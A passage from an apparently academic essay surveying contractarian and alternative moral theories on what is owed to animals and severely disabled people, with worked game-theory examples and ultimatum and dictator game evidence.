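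Duties to a being with secondary standing can still be directed duties. Bob, who would deal with Jane only if she accepted that his dog Rosko counted in his own right, was asking for a rule that creates such duties. Narveson, by contrast, thinks animals get at most indirect protection, chiefly as somebody's property. The two views differ when the owner is the cruel one. An owner may flog his horse if it is protected only as property, but he wrongs the horse if his neighbours have insisted on a rule that protects horses for their own sake.

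Cohen thinks standing comes in degrees, depending on how many people have duties to a being, which of its interests count, and how much those interests weigh against others. Perhaps everyone has a duty not to torture a dog, but only its owner has a duty to feed it. He expects the parties to favour human beings. They might discount the suffering of animals in drug trials, even where it exceeds the human benefit on some measures, but forbid any pain that experimenters could avoid without spoiling the study. Cohen also argues that human persons can have equal standing in some respects, so he does not think degrees of standing have to lead to oppression.

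This is fairly close to the way many people treat animals, which is a point in its favour. But dislike can change the terms of the bargain just as affection can. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, notes that Moehler explicitly allows for envy, hate and other antisocial desires. A few people who love wolves may then have to bargain against many shepherds who hate wolves.

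Caring also weakens the carer's own bargaining position. The landlord would pay up to 12 coins to keep the sister from resigning. An accountant who loved nobody could threaten to resign and get a raise of up to 12. But once the landlord has spent 10 on the roof, the sister can bargain for only 2 for herself.

### A being nobody loves

When the sister dies, the landlord can save his 10 coins, even though the tenant needs a roof as much as he did the week before. Eriksson (2022) points out in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that most parents love their disabled children, but that after the parents die there may be nobody who does. Some disabled people will have friends or partners to take their side, but others won't.

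Cohen faces a version of this problem with the Gila monster, a venomous lizard that few people care about. He suggests that people may owe it nothing directly, and that torturing one would at most wrong other human beings. Its saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes, so the parties might still forbid killing it needlessly. But a rule meant to preserve the supply of lizards would do little to protect a particular lizard that somebody wanted to hurt without killing.

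Cohen also allows that an animal's advocates may carry too little weight to win it any protection. The same could happen to human beings. An enslaved mother may love her child more than anyone else in the town loves theirs, but her owner could take by force any cooperation she tried to withhold. Her love therefore adds nothing to the right-hand side of the inequality. Attachment can protect the weak only when the people attached to them have power, and the families of powerless people are often powerless too.

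A contractarian could try to protect beings nobody loves with an argument from Kant, which Cohen mentions. Kant thought that cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy with suffering, and that this sympathy is useful in dealing with other people. If so, the landlord's neighbours have a selfish reason to want him to be gentle even with creatures they dislike. That may be true of some kinds of cruelty, but a butcher who kills lambs can be gentle with his children, and a landlord who neglects one helpless tenant may be scrupulous with everyone who can sue him. On this argument, the neighbours have a reason to object only if they fear that the cruelty will spread to them.

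Asking the weak to earn affection would not help much either. Eriksson imagines a disabled person who is not especially loving, and another who is loving but surrounded by people no sane person could love. It is hard to believe that either should go without food. She adds that a relationship is very unhealthy when one person's life depends on making the other feel loved, while the other can be as cruel as he likes.

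### Insurance

People who love nobody may still worry about their own old age. Fifty masons know that each year one of them will break a leg and lose a season's wages of 50 coins. If each pays 1 coin a year into a fund, the injured man gets his 50 coins back. On average a mason gets out only what he pays in, but he has exchanged a small risk of losing a season's wages for a small yearly payment, so a selfish mason has good reason to join.

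The man with the broken leg cannot make the others pay. They pay because each of them may be next, and a fund that abandons one member will soon have no contributors. Van Schoelandt makes a similar point about sleep. Everyone is helpless while asleep, yet hardly any society treats people's claims to justice as lapsing during that time. A theory of mutual advantage easily explains this, since sleepers wake up and those who are awake will need to sleep.

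Insurance gives much less protection to people born with severe disabilities, because a healthy mason already knows he is not one of them. He might want cover for a child he hopes to have, which would protect some people from birth. But that reason again depends on attachment, and it leaves out a child whose parents made no such arrangement.

Ramps and training can turn some people into contributors. Eriksson considers whether selfish people would pay for them, and they would if they got back more than they spent. If a ramp costs the town 30 coins and lets a clerk do work worth 40 to everyone else, the town has a prudential reason to build it. If the ramp costs 50, the town has no such reason, however much the clerk wants it.

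### The Provider-Recipient game

Peter Vanderschraaf's *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) tries to answer what he calls the Vulnerability Objection, that justice as mutual advantage would deny its benefits to the most vulnerable people. He thinks his critics assume that only people who can and do contribute to the gains from cooperation are owed a share, and he denies that the theory needs this Contribution Requirement. A cooperative scheme has to withhold benefits from members who *refuse* to do their part, or nobody would contribute, but it need not withhold them from people who are unable to.

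He supports this with the *indefinitely repeated Provider-Recipient game*, which he develops further in *Strategic Justice*. As Eriksson explains it, chance determines in each round whether an ordinary member is active or inactive. Active members either provide, by producing some good, or wait to receive. Inactive members can only receive. Members then form new pairs.

A provider who meets an active recipient has to offer a share. The recipient can accept it or destroy the whole good, leaving both with nothing. A provider who meets an inactive recipient keeps as much as he likes, and the recipient can do nothing about it. Game theorists call this second case a dictator game, and everyone who cannot retaliate is in the inactive recipient's position.

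Vanderschraaf's solution is a rule about reputation. Everyone starts out innocent, and a provider becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent person. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer, however generous, from a guilty one. An inactive person cannot punish a provider who keeps everything, but under this rule other people will do so later.

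A small village shows why this can work. The figures are invented, but the rules are Vanderschraaf's. The village has 120 people, of whom 20 have never been able to work and never will be. Each season, chance decides which 60 of the other 100 have a harvest, which 20 are healthy but have no harvest, and which 20 are ill. Each harvester brings in two sacks of grain and meets one of the 60 people who have none. The first sack keeps a person fed and is worth 10, while a second adds comfort and is worth 4. A harvester who keeps both sacks gets 14. If he shares, he and the other person get 10 each.

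| What harvesters do | Average per season for each of the 100 | Average per season for each of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, with nobody destroying the grain | 8.4 | 0 |
| Share only with healthy people | 9.6 | 0 |
| Share with everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Share with everyone except the 20 | 10.8 | 0 |

The 100 do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with people who can retaliate. They give up some second sacks, but each of them is ill one season in five, and in those seasons he gets a first sack that he badly needs.

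Now take a harvester who meets one of the 20. He could keep the second sack and gain 4, and she could not stop him. But he would then be guilty. In later seasons without a harvest he would get nothing. In seasons with one, a third of the people he met would be healthy and would destroy his grain, while he could keep both sacks from the rest. His average would fall to 0.6 × ⅔ × 14 = 5.6, compared with 10 if he had shared, so he would lose 4.4 in every later season. If w is again the weight he gives to the next round compared with the present one, sharing is at least as good when

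4 ≤ 4.4w/(1 − w)

which means that w must be at least about 0.48. At 0.8, he would gain 4 now and lose 17.6 later. He therefore has a prudential reason to feed a woman who can never do anything for him, as long as everybody else is keeping the rule. That is what makes it an equilibrium.

The calculation assumes that other people find out when the harvester refuses to share. A healthy woman who gets no grain can tell the whole village, but one who cannot speak needs somebody to notice. With w at 0.8, the harvester will share only if the chance that someone notices is at least about 23 per cent. A hungry recipient who punishes a guilty man by destroying his generous offer also gives up a sack worth 10, so she too needs a reason to act. The village could count anyone who accepts such an offer as guilty, but on these figures that would deter her from accepting only if w were about 0.7 or more.

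### Why include these twenty?

The last row of the table illustrates Eriksson's main criticism. Harvesters who share with one another in sickness and in health, but never with the 20, average 10.8, which is more than they get by sharing with everyone. This rule is also at least as stable, because a harvester who cheats another member now loses 5.2 in each later season. So the 100 have a selfish reason to keep the inclusive rule if they already have it, but also to prefer the other rule if they can agree to change. Eriksson says Vanderschraaf has shown that rational egoists *can* share with the permanently vulnerable, but not why they would choose to.

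If nobody could tell who was going to recover, the 100 would have to choose between helping all the inactive and helping none. Helping all would be better for them, because 10 is better than 9.6. But Eriksson thinks it is usually rather easy to identify people with permanent and severe disabilities. This kind of ignorance also protects people less as diagnosis improves.

Vanderschraaf does consider unequal luck, asking whether a member who always meets inactive recipients when he has something to provide would still gain from sharing equally with everyone. On Vanderschraaf's payoffs the member would, provided he is himself inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time. Eriksson replies that this is the wrong case to test, because the hard cases are people who are inactive nearly all the time, and the question is whether the others gain by including them.

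Vanderschraaf himself worries that the theory may include too much. He thinks that without the Contribution Requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and to certain nonhuman creatures. If the village replaced the 20 people with 20 old horses that each needed a sack of grain, or with 20 shrines at each of which harvesters had to leave a sack, every figure for the 100 would stay the same. The recipients do nothing in the game except receive, so the game is the same whether they are people, horses or shrines.

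The exclusive rule is also an equilibrium, so Vanderschraaf isn't committed to feeding shrines, but something outside the game has to determine who counts. As Eriksson says, a suitable system of punishment can make almost any behaviour stable among self-interested people. The slave-owners who punished one another for hiding runaways also had such a system.

Eriksson suspects that Vanderschraaf's theory relies on a moral belief that the vulnerable should not go hungry to pick out who they are. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of his bargain, and she thinks Vanderschraaf does something similar by requiring people to contribute only if they can. She finds his project more promising as an explanation of people's moral feelings. In the distant past, telling the permanently disabled from the temporarily ill may have taken more attention than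 it was worth, so a general tendency to share would have been in people's interest. That could be true, but villagers who can now tell the difference would still have no selfish reason to keep the habit.

### Whether the weak contribute after all

Someone who grounds obligation in self-interest could try to show that the weak give something back. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* examines several attempts to show this for people with severe intellectual disabilities. One argument is that they create jobs for carers. Beaudry replies that this assumes society ought to pay for their care, since making yoga mats would create jobs too. Another argument is that caring for them leads to better medicine and institutions, which may one day benefit everyone. But if a society found another way to get those benefits, it would no longer need disabled people to provide them.

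Eriksson considers the suggestion that the weak contribute by obeying the law. Selfish people will reward someone for obeying it only if he could do some damage by breaking it, and a person who cannot lift a spoon could do very little damage. Even if everyone agreed to leave him alone, he would still need somebody to feed him.

Beaudry considers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers's argument the best of this kind. Society runs on trust, and it is hard to know whom to trust. A merchant who is honest with a customer whose brothers could retaliate reveals little about his character, because anyone might do the same. If he also keeps his commitments to someone who cannot reward or punish him, other people have better evidence that he is reliable. Disabled people would then contribute to a climate of trust partly because they are vulnerable.

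Some people probably do judge one another in this way, but Beaudry doubts that it is the same kind of trust. A trader needs to be able to predict that the carter will turn up, whereas a severely disabled woman needs her carer to have her interests at heart, and people can have the first kind of trust without the second. Eriksson adds that people don't have to be disabled to contribute to a climate of trust. Also, a merchant who ignores disabled people looks less trustworthy only if his customers think he should have helped them. In a town where everyone thought they owed disabled people nothing, ignoring them would not make him look any less reliable with grain.

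### Humanity instead of justice

Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's vulnerability objection*, agrees that a rule protecting the vulnerable can be stable but denies that self-interest explains who it protects. He compares Vanderschraaf's game with one of his own, based on collections for sick workmates in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. In each period, one worker, chosen at random, falls sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. They give only to workers in good standing. A worker loses good standing by failing to contribute when he should, and regains it by contributing the next time.

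If each contribution is worth much more to the sick worker than to the giver, and the game is likely enough to continue, selfish workers can keep the scheme going. Sugden then adds a few people who get sick as often as anyone else but can never contribute, and a rule that they always have good standing. The scheme still works as long as there are not too many of them.

He does not think the relationship between these people and the others is mutually advantageous. He suggests imagining that such a scheme might have begun when two farmers who each needed help at harvest came to a tacit understanding. No such understanding would arise between someone who could help and someone who never could. In the village, the 100 do better with universal sharing than with none, but all of their gain comes from dealing with one another.

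Sugden thinks natural psychology can extend this protection to people who cannot contribute. People who believe that everyone who is not sick should contribute are only a small step from adding "if they can". They might also find it inhumane to exclude workmates who cannot pay through no fault of their own. Once they have adopted the wider rule, each of them has a selfish reason to follow it, and people resent those who break it. The result is a moral obligation, which Sugden considers sufficient, though in Hume's terms it is an obligation of humanity and not of justice.

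Humanity may be a better substitute for justice than it seems from the case of Hume's weak creatures, who could keep nothing that a human being wanted. Sugden relies on Hume's *Treatise*, where a father's duty to care for his children is one of humanity, and a rich man has a moral obligation to share some of his surplus with people in need. He assumes that Hume considered the father's duty as strict as the duty to repay a debt. He adds that every parish in eighteenth-century Britain had a legal duty to relieve its destitute inhabitants, so obligations of humanity could have the force of law.

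This is the most believable account of how self-interest could protect people who can never contribute, because it relies on self-interest for only part of the explanation. Members bring the vulnerable into the scheme out of concern for them, and selfish members then comply for fear of losing their own standing. But a strict defender of the four premises cannot accept the first step, since interests in the narrow sense do not include that concern.

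### Whether protection has to be guaranteed

Van Schoelandt separates three complaints that critics tend to conflate. The first is that a theory of mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable. A single possible case of protection is enough to refute this, and Vanderschraaf's game provides one. The second is that such a theory does not *guarantee* protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this but argues that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. The third is that protection is *unlikely*, which he treats as a subject for further research into what makes protection more or less likely.

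Von Platz (2022) argues in *The silver bullet* that Vanderschraaf's possible case misses the point. As von Platz understands the objection, justice requires equal basic concern for the vulnerable and everyone else in *all* the relevant situations. The game shows only that mutual advantage can include concern for the vulnerable in some of them.

Von Platz is asking too much if he wants a guarantee that villagers will feed anyone. No moral theory can provide that, and it would be unfair to demand it of contractarians alone. But most critics want only a theory on which a village that lets the 20 starve does wrong, whatever its customs. If justice consists of whatever mutually advantageous convention a village happens to have, then nobody in a village that excludes the 20 treats them unjustly. Van Schoelandt can reply that the 20 might still have claims of some other kind, but those claims would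 need a different ground.

Another question is whom a provider wrongs if he keeps both sacks. Van Schoelandt sets this aside, but notes that some critics would object to a society that gave the vulnerable everything they needed if the duty to provide it were owed to somebody else. In the village, a harvester who gives a disabled woman nothing breaks a rule that the 100 enforce for their own reasons. They may all say he wronged her, but if they changed the rule next year, she would have no grounds to say that they had wronged her by doing so.

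Beaudry thinks all the self-interested arguments give people with severe intellectual disabilities a status that is either *derivative*, because it comes from someone else's interests, or *contingent*, because it would disappear if the facts changed. Derivative protection can be very good while it lasts. A king's infant son is probably the safest child in the country, and the fact that his protection comes from his father makes him no less safe. A disabled man with a rich and devoted sister may need no better protection in practice.

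Contingency is a more serious problem. A contractarian can point out that, on this account, everyone's standing is contingent, including that of the grain trader's customers. But a customer who loses her brothers can find new allies, learn a trade or move to another town, while the tenant with the leaking roof can do nothing to replace his sister. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) reports that many people find it deeply unjust that illness or disability alone should leave someone dependent on other people's changing goodwill.

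Beaudry would keep contract theory for bargaining between strangers, which he thinks it suits, but he thinks it goes wrong when philosophers apply it to relationships that are mainly about care. In his view, those who try to include disabled people by lowering the requirements for joining the contract, or by finding some overlooked contribution, have usually assumed from the start that these people are members of society to whom others owe a great deal. That would explain why the philosophers look for another argument each time one fails, while nobody does the same for the shrines.

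## Grounds for duty that do not depend on power

A theory can start openly from the belief that people owe a great deal to those who are no use to them. It then does not have to show that people are useful to explain what they are owed. It rejects premise 1, that an agent has reason to do only what serves its own interests, or premise 3, that such reasons can ground moral obligations. These theories differ a good deal in whom they protect, and they also need an answer to Big, who would burn Little alive for one extra happy day.

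### Choosing without knowing who one is

Carruthers, in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book, describes the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance as knowing general truths about psychology and economics but not who they are. They choose rules for broadly selfish reasons, since each expects to want happiness, freedom and power whoever he turns out to be. Rawls does not need to assume they are kind, because they lack the information they would need to benefit from cruel rules.

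Suppose ten people must decide whether to allow forced labour in a quarry. If they allow it, nine of them will have lives worth 12 and the tenth, who cuts the stone, will have a life worth 1. If they forbid it, all ten will have lives worth 10. People who know they are among the nine have a selfish reason to allow it, but behind the veil anyone might be the tenth. Rawls thinks the parties would follow the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the arrangement whose worst-off member does best, so they would forbid forced labour.

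Farrelly (2004), in the collection *Contemporary Political Theory*, notes that John Harsanyi questions whether maximin is rational. In the quarry case the average life is worth 10.9 with forced labour and 10 without it, so a chooser who maximised expected value would allow it. Rawls also has a principle of equal basic liberties, which takes priority over economic gains and would rule out forced labour directly. But the parties have to choose that principle too, and those who maximise expected value might not. The tenth person's safety therefore depends on the parties' caution as well as their ignorance.

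Rawls set limits on what his theory of justice covers. Farrelly points out that Rawls worked it out for the simpler case of a society of "normal, fully cooperating members". In a passage that Boonin-Vail quotes in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Rawls also admitted that the theory seemed "to leave out of account how we are to conduct ourselves toward animals". He thought cruelty to animals was wrong but did not think his theory explained why.

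These limits have little to do with power. In 1963 Rawls wrote that people owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, and Lister (2010) stresses in *Justice and Reciprocity* that this includes people who can neither retaliate nor be useful. The carter with no brothers easily meets this condition. Samuel Freeman adds that in Rawls's later *A Theory of Justice* such capacities are sufficient but not necessary for being owed justice, so infants can be owed justice too.

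Rawls thought that people will keep to fair rules only if they expect others to do the same, and critics worry that this excludes anyone who cannot contribute. Lister, like Vanderschraaf, distinguishes people who cannot contribute from those who will not, but for a different reason. He thinks the point of sharing fairly is to recognise one another as equals, so refusing to work when you could is disrespectful to others in a way that being unable to work is not.

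Lister also thinks some duties do not depend on reciprocity. Someone who can save a drowning man with little effort or risk must do so, even if the man would have let his rescuer drown. That seems right, and such a duty protects people who cannot be expected to return favours. It is less clear what mutual recognition could mean with someone whose disability prevents her from having any idea of equality.

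### Humans in, animals out

Hiding from the contractors how much power they have does not protect every powerless being. In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay, Carruthers grants that most animals have beliefs and desires and can suffer. But he denies that they are *rational agents*, beings that can govern their behaviour by general rules and think about what would happen if most people followed those rules. Rational agents make the contract for selfish reasons, and they know that none of them will turn out to be a cow, so they have no reason to ask for a rule that protects cows.

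Infants and people with severe dementia are not rational agents in this sense either, but Carruthers has two arguments for including them. The first is based on social stability. The parties want rules that will keep the peace, so they must choose rules that people can bear to live under. If a society protected senile people only in the way it protects their relatives' property, the state could kill an old man for his organs and pay his family compensation. His family would resist with violence, and others would join them. The parties foresee this, so they give moral standing to every human being.

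The second argument, from *Contractualism and Animals*, is a slippery slope argument. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a slow person from a severely disabled one. A rule that gave rights only to rational agents would therefore encourage people to also deny rights to anyone they considered stupid or deviant. Carruthers thinks the line between human beings and other animals is sharp enough to avoid this danger.

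The first argument still depends on retaliation, since it relies on the family's readiness to fight. It improves on leaving each person's protection to whoever happens to love him, because the resulting rule covers all human beings. But the parties could keep the peace almost as well with a rule that left out severely disabled people who have no living relatives. The case for including these people depends on the slippery slope, that is, on a prediction about how people would abuse a narrower rule.

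Some societies practised infanticide without becoming brutal in general. Carruthers replies that they relied on traditional beliefs that modern people feel free to question, and that nearly all of them lived close to starvation. The point about starvation is good, because parents who abandon a baby they cannot feed may still think it had a claim on them. But neither reply shows that a modern society would become brutal if it allowed infanticide.

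Carruthers tests his view by imagining Astrid, who leaves the solar system forever in a rocket with no means of contacting anyone, so nobody on Earth can retaliate against her or withdraw their cooperation. She takes her grandfather and the *Mona Lisa*, which she owns. Carruthers is prepared to say that she does nothing wrong if she gets bored and throws darts at the painting. But if her grandfather becomes senile and she throws darts at him, she violates the rights that the contract gives to all human beings.

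It is harder to explain why torturing the cat is wrong. Carruthers could say that torturing a cat on Earth offends people who love animals, but none of them will ever find out what Astrid does. He concludes that she acts wrongly because she shows herself to be cruel, and cruelty is a bad trait because cruel people tend to hurt human beings. An act can reveal a bad character even when it harms no one with standing. In another of his examples, a doctor at a medical conference calmly sips her martini while a man has a heart attack in a bar full of other doctors. The others save him, but she has still behaved badly.

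This explains why most people would condemn Astrid, but it makes the wrongness of her act depend on her culture. Carruthers accepts that in a society without pets, where people separate their attitudes to animals from those to humans, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of the meat may not be displaying cruelty. The dog suffers just as much there, so it is hard to believe that strangling it is wrong only where people keep pets.

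Boonin-Vail accepts Carruthers's framework for the sake of argument and claims that it protects animals much better than Carruthers thinks. Carruthers had told people upset by factory farming not to think about it, as one might tell someone who disapproves of a neighbour's sex life. But a party behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be someone who cannot help thinking about it. She has to compare the risk of that distress with the small benefit of having meat sauce instead of tomato sauce. Boonin-Vail argues that she would still allow private homosexual relationships, because banning them would harm gay people far more than permitting them would harm those who disapprove.

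Carruthers also excuses farm workers, arguing that earning a living is not a trivial motive. Boonin-Vail replies that this does not excuse their customers, who could eat something else. A person too squeamish to hurt an animal himself may still show indifference by paying someone else to do it.

The parties give infants moral standing because doing so protects rational agents from abuse. They also want people to care about animals for the animals' own sake, because this makes people kinder to other human beings. Carruthers says that caring about animals in this way is useful but that their standing is an illusion. Boonin-Vail answers that infants' standing would then be an illusion too, since the parties' reasons for protecting infants are just as indirect. Carruthers can point out that the parties give infants actual rights and only encourage sympathy for animals. That difference is important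 in practice, but it does not show that infants, unlike animals, matter in their own right.

### Putting reason behind the veil

Tom Regan proposed a simpler way to include animals: hiding the parties' species from them. Mark Rowlands develops the idea by hiding their rationality as well. The ability to reason is unearned, like sex or strength, so he thinks it should not affect which rules the parties choose. A party who might turn out to be a hen would consider hens' interests when choosing rules about cages. Garner (2012) reports in *Much Ado About Nothing?* that Rowlands calls contract theory, properly understood, the "greatest ally" of animal rights.

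The veil does not require anyone actually to lack the knowledge it hides, so it doesn't matter that a hen could not take part in the discussion. *Contractualism and Animals* grants that rational people could set aside the fact that they are rational, just as they can set aside their sex. But Carruthers objects that setting aside rationality ruins the explanation of morality that made the contract attractive. In that explanation, rational agents construct moral rules so that they can live together, and their wish to live together gives them a reason to care about the rules. If the parties have to protect beings that could never join in, he thinks, it is no longer clear where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it.

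He makes a related charge of circularity against the proposal that some parties should represent animals, as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its owner's will. Nobody would appoint such a representative unless they already thought the dog's interests mattered. Morality would then consist of the rules that people would choose if they already believed that animals had moral standing.

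The charge is fair, but it also applies to Rawls. Carruthers admits that the designer of the veil relies on moral beliefs in deciding what to hide. Rawls hides race and sex because he thinks they should not affect what people are entitled to, and Rowlands adds species and rationality for a similar reason. Carruthers can reply that people disagree much more about species than about race, but people in a slave-owning society would have disagreed about race too.

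### Vetoes and trustees

Carruthers thinks Scanlon's version of the contract can explain why sex and race are irrelevant without assuming it. Scanlon's parties know who they are, but each wants rules that nobody with the same aim could reasonably reject. A rule favouring men fails because women can reject it. Cows cannot reject a rule that excludes them, and some people would reject a rule giving cows moral standing because of what people would have to give up.

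The women's veto serves the same purpose as the customer's brothers in the grain market, but it is a large improvement because no woman needs any actual power to use it. It still works only for beings that can object. A party who loves animals can object on her own behalf, but Carruthers thinks this carries little weight. If she could reject any rule that offended her deepest concerns, someone else could reject a rule allowing people to worship as they please, and the parties would never agree on anything.

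Scanlon is less dismissive. According to Garner, Scanlon suggested in 1982 that a trustee might take part on behalf of a being that cannot agree to anything. Things must be able to go better or worse for that being, in ways similar enough to ours to compare, and we must have some idea of what it is like to be that being. A creature that feels pain probably meets these conditions, although Scanlon was not sure they were sufficient.

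By 1998 Scanlon preferred another account, which Elmore (2021) explains in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*. On this account, torturing a cat is wrong because pain is bad, but the torturer does not wrong *the cat*. People owe justification only to beings that can assess reasons, so nobody has a directed duty to the cat. Elmore thinks this is hard to reconcile with Scanlon's own observation that a person who hurts an animal can feel guilty towards it, and not merely sorry that there is more pain in the world.

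Scanlon allows trustees for human beings who will never be able to assess reasons, on the ground that they were born to human parents. Elmore agrees with the philosopher Matthew Talbert that this is favouritism towards one's own species. Talbert also points out that Scanlon's theory already gives ordinary adults something like a trustee, since it depends on what they could reasonably reject if they were thoughtful enough, whatever they actually say. An idealised spokesman who can object for a thoughtless man can presumably object for a dog too. Scanlon could reply that the thoughtless man might learn to object for himself, but that would exclude some of the human beings he wants to include.

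Barry's theory, *justice as impartiality*, uses a contract like Scanlon's. He prefers it to mutual advantage, which lets the strong dominate the weak. According to Lister, Allan Gibbard suggested a middle position, in which people return good treatment on principle rather than from calculation. Barry answered that this still excludes people born unable to give anything in return.

Barry was also sympathetic to animals, and asked why Rawls could represent a day-old infant but not a monkey or a dog. Garner doubts that Barry's own theory can do any better. The parties to his contract know they are human, so an animal's welfare counts only as something that some people value. Garner thinks they might agree to ban gratuitous cruelty, but a farming company could veto any rule that threatened its profits. Garner may be too pessimistic, since the company's objection has to be reasonable. But no party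 to the contract objects on the animals' behalf, so the company's losses are weighed only against the distress of people who care about the animals.

Barry also lets citizens use a fair vote to settle some disagreements about what is valuable. Britain's 2004 ban on hunting with hounds shows that such votes can help animals, but Garner points out that a later Parliament can reverse them. If a fox has a claim not to be torn apart, that claim should not depend on who sits in the House of Commons.

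### Duties without a contract

In a 1990 article that Farrelly reprints in part, Allen Buchanan distinguishes two kinds of theory of justice. Under *justice as reciprocity*, a being has claims only if it can contribute to the gains from cooperation or, in Hume's version, do harm. Under *subject-centred justice*, its claims come from its own characteristics. Buchanan counts Gauthier's theory as justice as reciprocity, citing Gauthier's example of purple people who have nothing to gain from treating green people well and so are under no moral restraint towards them. Buchanan argues that even Gauthier's proviso against exploiting others protects only potential cooperators.

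Buchanan puts Rawls in the second group, the subject-centred theories, because Rawls's later work starts from an ideal of people as free and equal, and he reports that Rawls confirmed this in conversation. A subject-centred theory can therefore include a contract, but it does not need one. Buchanan also notes that American law gives every person the same basic rights regardless of what they contribute.

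An example from Scanlon makes subject-centred justice attractive. Out of devotion to you, a friend would steal a stranger's kidney to save your life. You might be grateful, but you would also notice that you are safe from him only because he likes you. Elmore compares this with how people treat dogs and pigs, which are probably about equally intelligent. If only people's fondness for dogs protects a dog, nobody has recognised anything about the dog itself that would count against harming it.

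Peter Singer holds that the ability to suffer is enough to make a being's interests count morally. He thinks pain of the same intensity and length counts equally, whether the victim is a trader or a hen. As a utilitarian, he thinks people should bring about the best overall balance of good over bad for everyone affected. *Utilitarianism and Contractualism*, another chapter of Carruthers's book, describes how someone might arrive at such a view. On this account, people naturally feel sympathy for suffering they can see, but unseen suffering and the suffering of strangers are just as real, so reason requires people to extend the same sympathy to everyone who suffers equally.

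This view protects the powerless and places the heaviest duties on the powerful, because they can prevent the most suffering. But it protects a being's interests only by counting them, so other interests can outweigh them. In the quarry example, forced labour produces lives worth 109 in total, while freedom produces 100. A utilitarian can reply that real forced labour hardly ever has such good results, and that people who start making exceptions will make terrible ones. Those replies are sensible, but the man in the quarry might want a stronger guarantee against being forced to work.

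Martha Nussbaum bases what a creature is owed on the kind of life characteristic of it. A hen kept in a tiny cage and drugged so that she felt no distress would not suffer, but she could not spread her wings or scratch for food. On Nussbaum's view, she would still be missing things to which she has a claim. Nussbaum also objects to tying justice to the capacity for a sense of justice, because this seems to exclude people with severe cognitive disabilities, whom her own approach easily includes. The difficulty is deciding which parts of a characteristic life deserve protection, since cats characteristically torment mice.

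Kant takes a narrower view, that people have duties *concerning* animals but owe those duties only to human beings. Carruthers's argument from character is a version of this. Boonin-Vail traces it back at least to medieval philosophers, who told a story about Athenians condemning a child for blinding crows because they thought he would grow up to be cruel to men. In the story, the crows' injuries matter only as evidence about the child, so the Athenians would have had no complaint if they could have been sure that he would always be gentle with people.

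Christine Korsgaard revises Kant on this point. According to Elmore, she holds that a conscious animal is *someone*, as a human being is. An animal in pain perceives a reason to change its condition, and a person who hears its cries and pities it perceives that reason too. So people have duties to the animal itself. For Korsgaard, Astrid should put down the darts because of what they do to the cat, even though Astrid will never meet another human being.

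### What to say to Big

Big can agree that all these theories are consistent and still ask what they have to do with him. Carruthers thinks human beings have an innate desire to justify themselves to one another, which evolved because it helped the species survive. If he is right, most people have a motive to be moral that does not depend on calculating their own advantage. But Big may have been born without this desire. Rational Martians, who Carruthers says would have full moral standing, might also lack it. The utilitarian argument extends a person's sympathy from those nearby to everyone else, so it does not work on someone who has no sympathy to begin with.

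Korsgaard does not have to assume that Big feels pity. She could say that Little's screams give him a reason whether or not he notices it, much as a deaf man has a reason to get out of the way of a cart he can't hear. Big will reply that the deaf man is in danger himself, whereas the fire will burn someone else.

Big also assumes that only his own pain gives him a reason to act. He does not feel Little's pain, but he does not yet feel next year's toothache either, and he sees a dentist now to prevent it. If he asks why anyone else's pain should concern him, Little can ask why only his own should. Big can answer, without contradicting himself, that the toothache will be his. But that does not prove that other people's pain gives him no reason to act, as premise 1 requires.

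Little can therefore say that Big would wrong him, even if Little is neither useful nor dangerous. Saying so will not stop Big from lighting the fire, but it may persuade other people to stop him, if enough of them care what happens to Little when they have nothing to gain from him.

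## How people treat those who cannot hit back

Whether anyone would step in to save Little depends on how people treat those who can neither help nor hurt them. Experiments and history provide some evidence about this, which we can use to test the claim that people behave decently towards others because they need or fear them. The evidence alone cannot show what people owe one another. But defenders of the self-interest account often present it as the realistic view of morality, and it looks less realistic if people regularly do things it does not predict.

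### Offers with and without a threat

In the *ultimatum game*, an experimenter gives a sum of money to one player, the proposer, who offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, each keeps their share, and if he refuses, both get nothing. In the *dictator game*, the stranger has to take whatever the other player gives him, like the villagers in Vanderschraaf's game who could never work.

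A selfish proposer can have reason to make a generous offer in the ultimatum game, so generous offers do not show that proposers are kind. If the recipient refuses, both players get nothing. Suppose there are 10 coins to divide, half of all recipients refuse an offer of 2, and nobody refuses an offer of 4. A proposer who offers 2 keeps 8 half the time, or 4 on average, while one who offers 4 always keeps 6. A completely selfish proposer therefore offers 4. The same person offers nothing in the dictator game, because the recipient cannot refuse.

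Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, had students play the ultimatum and dictator games, some for real money and some for none. When the money was real, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly. A taste for fairness should produce the same division in both, so fairness alone cannot explain the offers. Doubling the stakes from 5 dollars to 10 did not change this. Both paid results could be replicated, but the result of the unpaid ultimatum game could not, which is a good reason to distrust what people say they would do with imaginary money.

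Later work gives a better estimate of the difference. Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) combined the results of many ultimatum games and found that the average offer was 40 per cent and that recipients refused about one offer in six. *Dictator games* (Engel 2011) combined more than a hundred dictator experiments and found that about 64 per cent of dictators gave something, with an average gift of 28.3 per cent of the money. Losing the power to refuse therefore seems to reduce a recipient's share by about 12 percentage points, or a little under a third. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different players.

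More than a third of dictators gave nothing, so those who gave anything must have given somewhat over 40 per cent on average, about as much as proposers give when they face a threat. Most of the fall in giving without a threat seems to come from people who stop giving altogether, so what a powerless recipient gets depends heavily on which sort of person he meets.

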